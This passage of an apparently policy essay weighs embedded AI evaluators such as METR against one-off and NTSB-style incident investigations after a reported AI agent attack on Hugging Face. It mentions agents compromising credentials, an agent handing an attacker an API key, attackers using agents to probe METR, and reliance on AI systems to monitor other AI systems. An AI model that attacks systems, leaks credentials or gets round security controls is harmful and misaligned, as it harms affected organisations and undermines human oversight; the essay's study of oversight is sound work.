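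More time would hardly have reduced the evaluators' reliance on AI. A transcript of three million tokens is roughly 2.25 million words, which would take a person about 19 days to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 24,000 days, and six evaluators would have had 168 days between them. The problem is likely to grow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, expects companies that automate their research to run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He argues in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) that people will then depend on AI-generated explanations to understand what is happening. A standing team could at least test its AI analysts in advance on logs whose contents it already knew.

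### Capture

An evaluator who works with the same people every day may come to share their outlook, as some bank examiners did at the New York Fed. One-off investigators face this risk too. The Hugging Face team spent only six days on site, yet it admitted that hopes of future cooperation had influenced its drafting.

Cotra's remedy for both is for evaluators to publish their evidence and explain how they analysed it. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators are "competent and hard-hitting", and a company would gain less from inviting a friendly one. She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this, although METR did not publish its code or the prompts it gave its AI analysts. The remedy works badly when the evidence is secret, as most of the best evidence in the November study was.

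### Too few people

Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubts that six people can audit Anthropic, told Global Security Mag that he had seen the same problem in security audits of large organisations. He said two auditors make real findings in the areas they have time to cover, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He still preferred METR's access to none, and advised people to treat its findings as results from a pilot.

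Random sampling partly addresses his complaint. If evaluators read 600 randomly chosen passages from agents' logs and find no deception, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of all passages contain deception they would recognise. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the sample size.) But 0.5% of a million passages is 5,000, and a successful attack might leave traces in only a few. A small team can measure common problems fairly well but can't rule out rare ones.

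Evaluators also have few people to send. METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and still has fewer than 50. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. Teams of six at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would take up about half of METR's staff. One such team would work about 1,400 person-days a year, enough for more than 20 investigations the size of the Hugging Face one, even assuming that all three of its investigators worked full-time from the agreement to publication.

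The companies compete with outside evaluators for the same people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in economics, politics or philosophy, and suggests that access may tempt outside experts even more than money. Embedded evaluators get some of that access without changing employer, which could help METR recruit, but they also work beside people with better-paid jobs. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for verification and draw engineers and auditors into the field. That seems plausible, but it would take years.

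### False reassurance

The presence of evaluators at a company may persuade people that it has been checked before anyone has checked it. The day after Anthropic announced that METR would have access, John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Global Security Mag that the arrangement was "the best news I've seen all week".

A company can use a one-off report in the same way. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its agents' logs, the company referred him to the METR and Redwood investigation, among other documents. Casar's office called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. Even Blumenthal, who asked in his letter whether OpenAI had restricted the investigators' access, called their work an "independent audit", although they had no mandate to examine the company's safeguards.

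Evaluators can state plainly what they did not examine. For example, Tom's Guide reports that METR said in its summary of its Opus 5.5 tests that they did not cover the model's alignment. An embedded team may go months without publishing anything that could include such a warning. Fixed publication dates would help, because readers would then notice a missing report.

### New security exposure

Every evaluator with confidential access is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) is unusually frank about its own two security incidents.

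In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, using an application that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the application switched off its login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with an AI developer, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run about $600,000 worth of queries on public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and often produce odd errors. The developer had also provided the credits free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the usage and had no way to cap spending on the key.

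In May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to the most advanced models. The hackers used agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their login details. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could expose unpublished data, and the database behind it accidentally contained some sensitive output from AI models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

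The researcher in the first incident had no access to sensitive data, which suggests that METR's internal barriers worked. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public websites onto separate systems.

Neither incident involved embedded staff, and embedding probably reduces this kind of risk. METR's team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's laptops, so fewer secrets need to reach METR's own systems. But evaluators in a continuing arrangement are exposed to secrets for years, rather than the weeks an investigation takes, and they remember what they have read after they return the laptops.

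### Shared blind spots

METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder. If its methods miss some kind of danger, they may miss it at all five companies. Many people in the field also work near each other. METR shares a building in Berkeley with several other AI safety groups, including Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project one floor above.

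Separate investigations don't solve this if companies keep using the same people. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence would bring in scientists from other backgrounds, who would gain less than company employees from faster AI development. Developers could also give the same question to two evaluators who use different methods. OpenAI's four assessors use different methods but also have different questions, so they are unlikely to catch one another's mistakes. The advantage of having one evaluator at several companies is that it can compare them.

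### Investigators with legal powers

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. They made the proposal in The Guardian, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises it. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, interview employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had needed OpenAI's consent to do so.

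Investigations would also include protections for developers. An investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and would have to be limited to the incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and a single agency would take priority so that companies did not face duplicate investigations.

With suitable powers, such a board could remove the limits that remain under a continuing arrangement. It could set its own scope, decide what to publish, and order OpenAI to preserve the main model and let investigators test it under guard. It could also collect evidence from other companies, such as Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own systems, and the four other platforms where the agents had compromised credentials. An evaluator inside OpenAI has no right to those companies' records.

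But a board can begin only after somebody has recognised that something happened. Anthropic's January break-in would not have triggered an investigation for about seven months, and a gradual acceleration might never trigger one. NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. The board would also need the same scarce specialists, and Arnold and Llerena expect it to work with organisations such as METR.

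Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general have opened a broader inquiry, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. But Arnold and Llerena argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. Employees may also say as little as possible to an official looking for a violation. US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, and an AI board might need similar protection to get frank answers.

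### Painter's testimony and other views

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Painter (2026) wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" from AI systems. He told the senators that agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days. Agents do so much, so quickly, that people often can't supervise them in detail, and companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

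Painter asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about what the most advanced models can do, how well safeguards work and what incidents have occurred (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). His request is closer to Cotra's position than to the proposal for an accident board. Either a continuing arrangement or a one-off investigation could satisfy it if the terms allowed enough to be published.

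Senator Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. That would increase the need for investigators who can determine what caused an incident. It could also make companies less willing to host embedded evaluators, whose notes might help someone sue them. Senator Andy Kim warned that voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure, and Blumenthal said that companies could stop being "morally bound" by the White House Accord. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

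Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that the government should look beyond single incidents and evaluate systemic failures to inform regulation. OpenAI itself asked Congress on 9 September for mandatory safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Such notices could trigger investigations by an accident board.

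Congress, like everyone else, has too few independent experts to call on. The witnesses in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) include Painter and Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI named both their organisations among its embedded assessors.

### Combining the two

METR's July 2026 proposal combines continuous record-keeping with separate investigations. Developers would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead, or at least review, in-depth investigations of the most serious ones. An embedded evaluator could check that the log was complete, track gradual changes and show investigators where to find the records. A board with legal powers could take over if an incident was serious or the company stopped cooperating.

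Continuing evaluation and incident investigation should go to different people, because an evaluator who was present before an incident may have missed the warning signs. METR is close to holding both jobs at Anthropic. It reviewed Opus 4.6 in March and was investigating the company's incidents by October, according to Tom's Guide. METR could not have known about the January break-in at the time of its March review, but a full account of why the break-in went unnoticed for so long would have to consider the outside reviews too.

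In US aviation, the FAA certifies aircraft and the NTSB investigates accidents. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and can criticise its work. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would not create a separate investigator for AI, so the verifier that the developer had already hired would presumably carry out any assessment after an incident.
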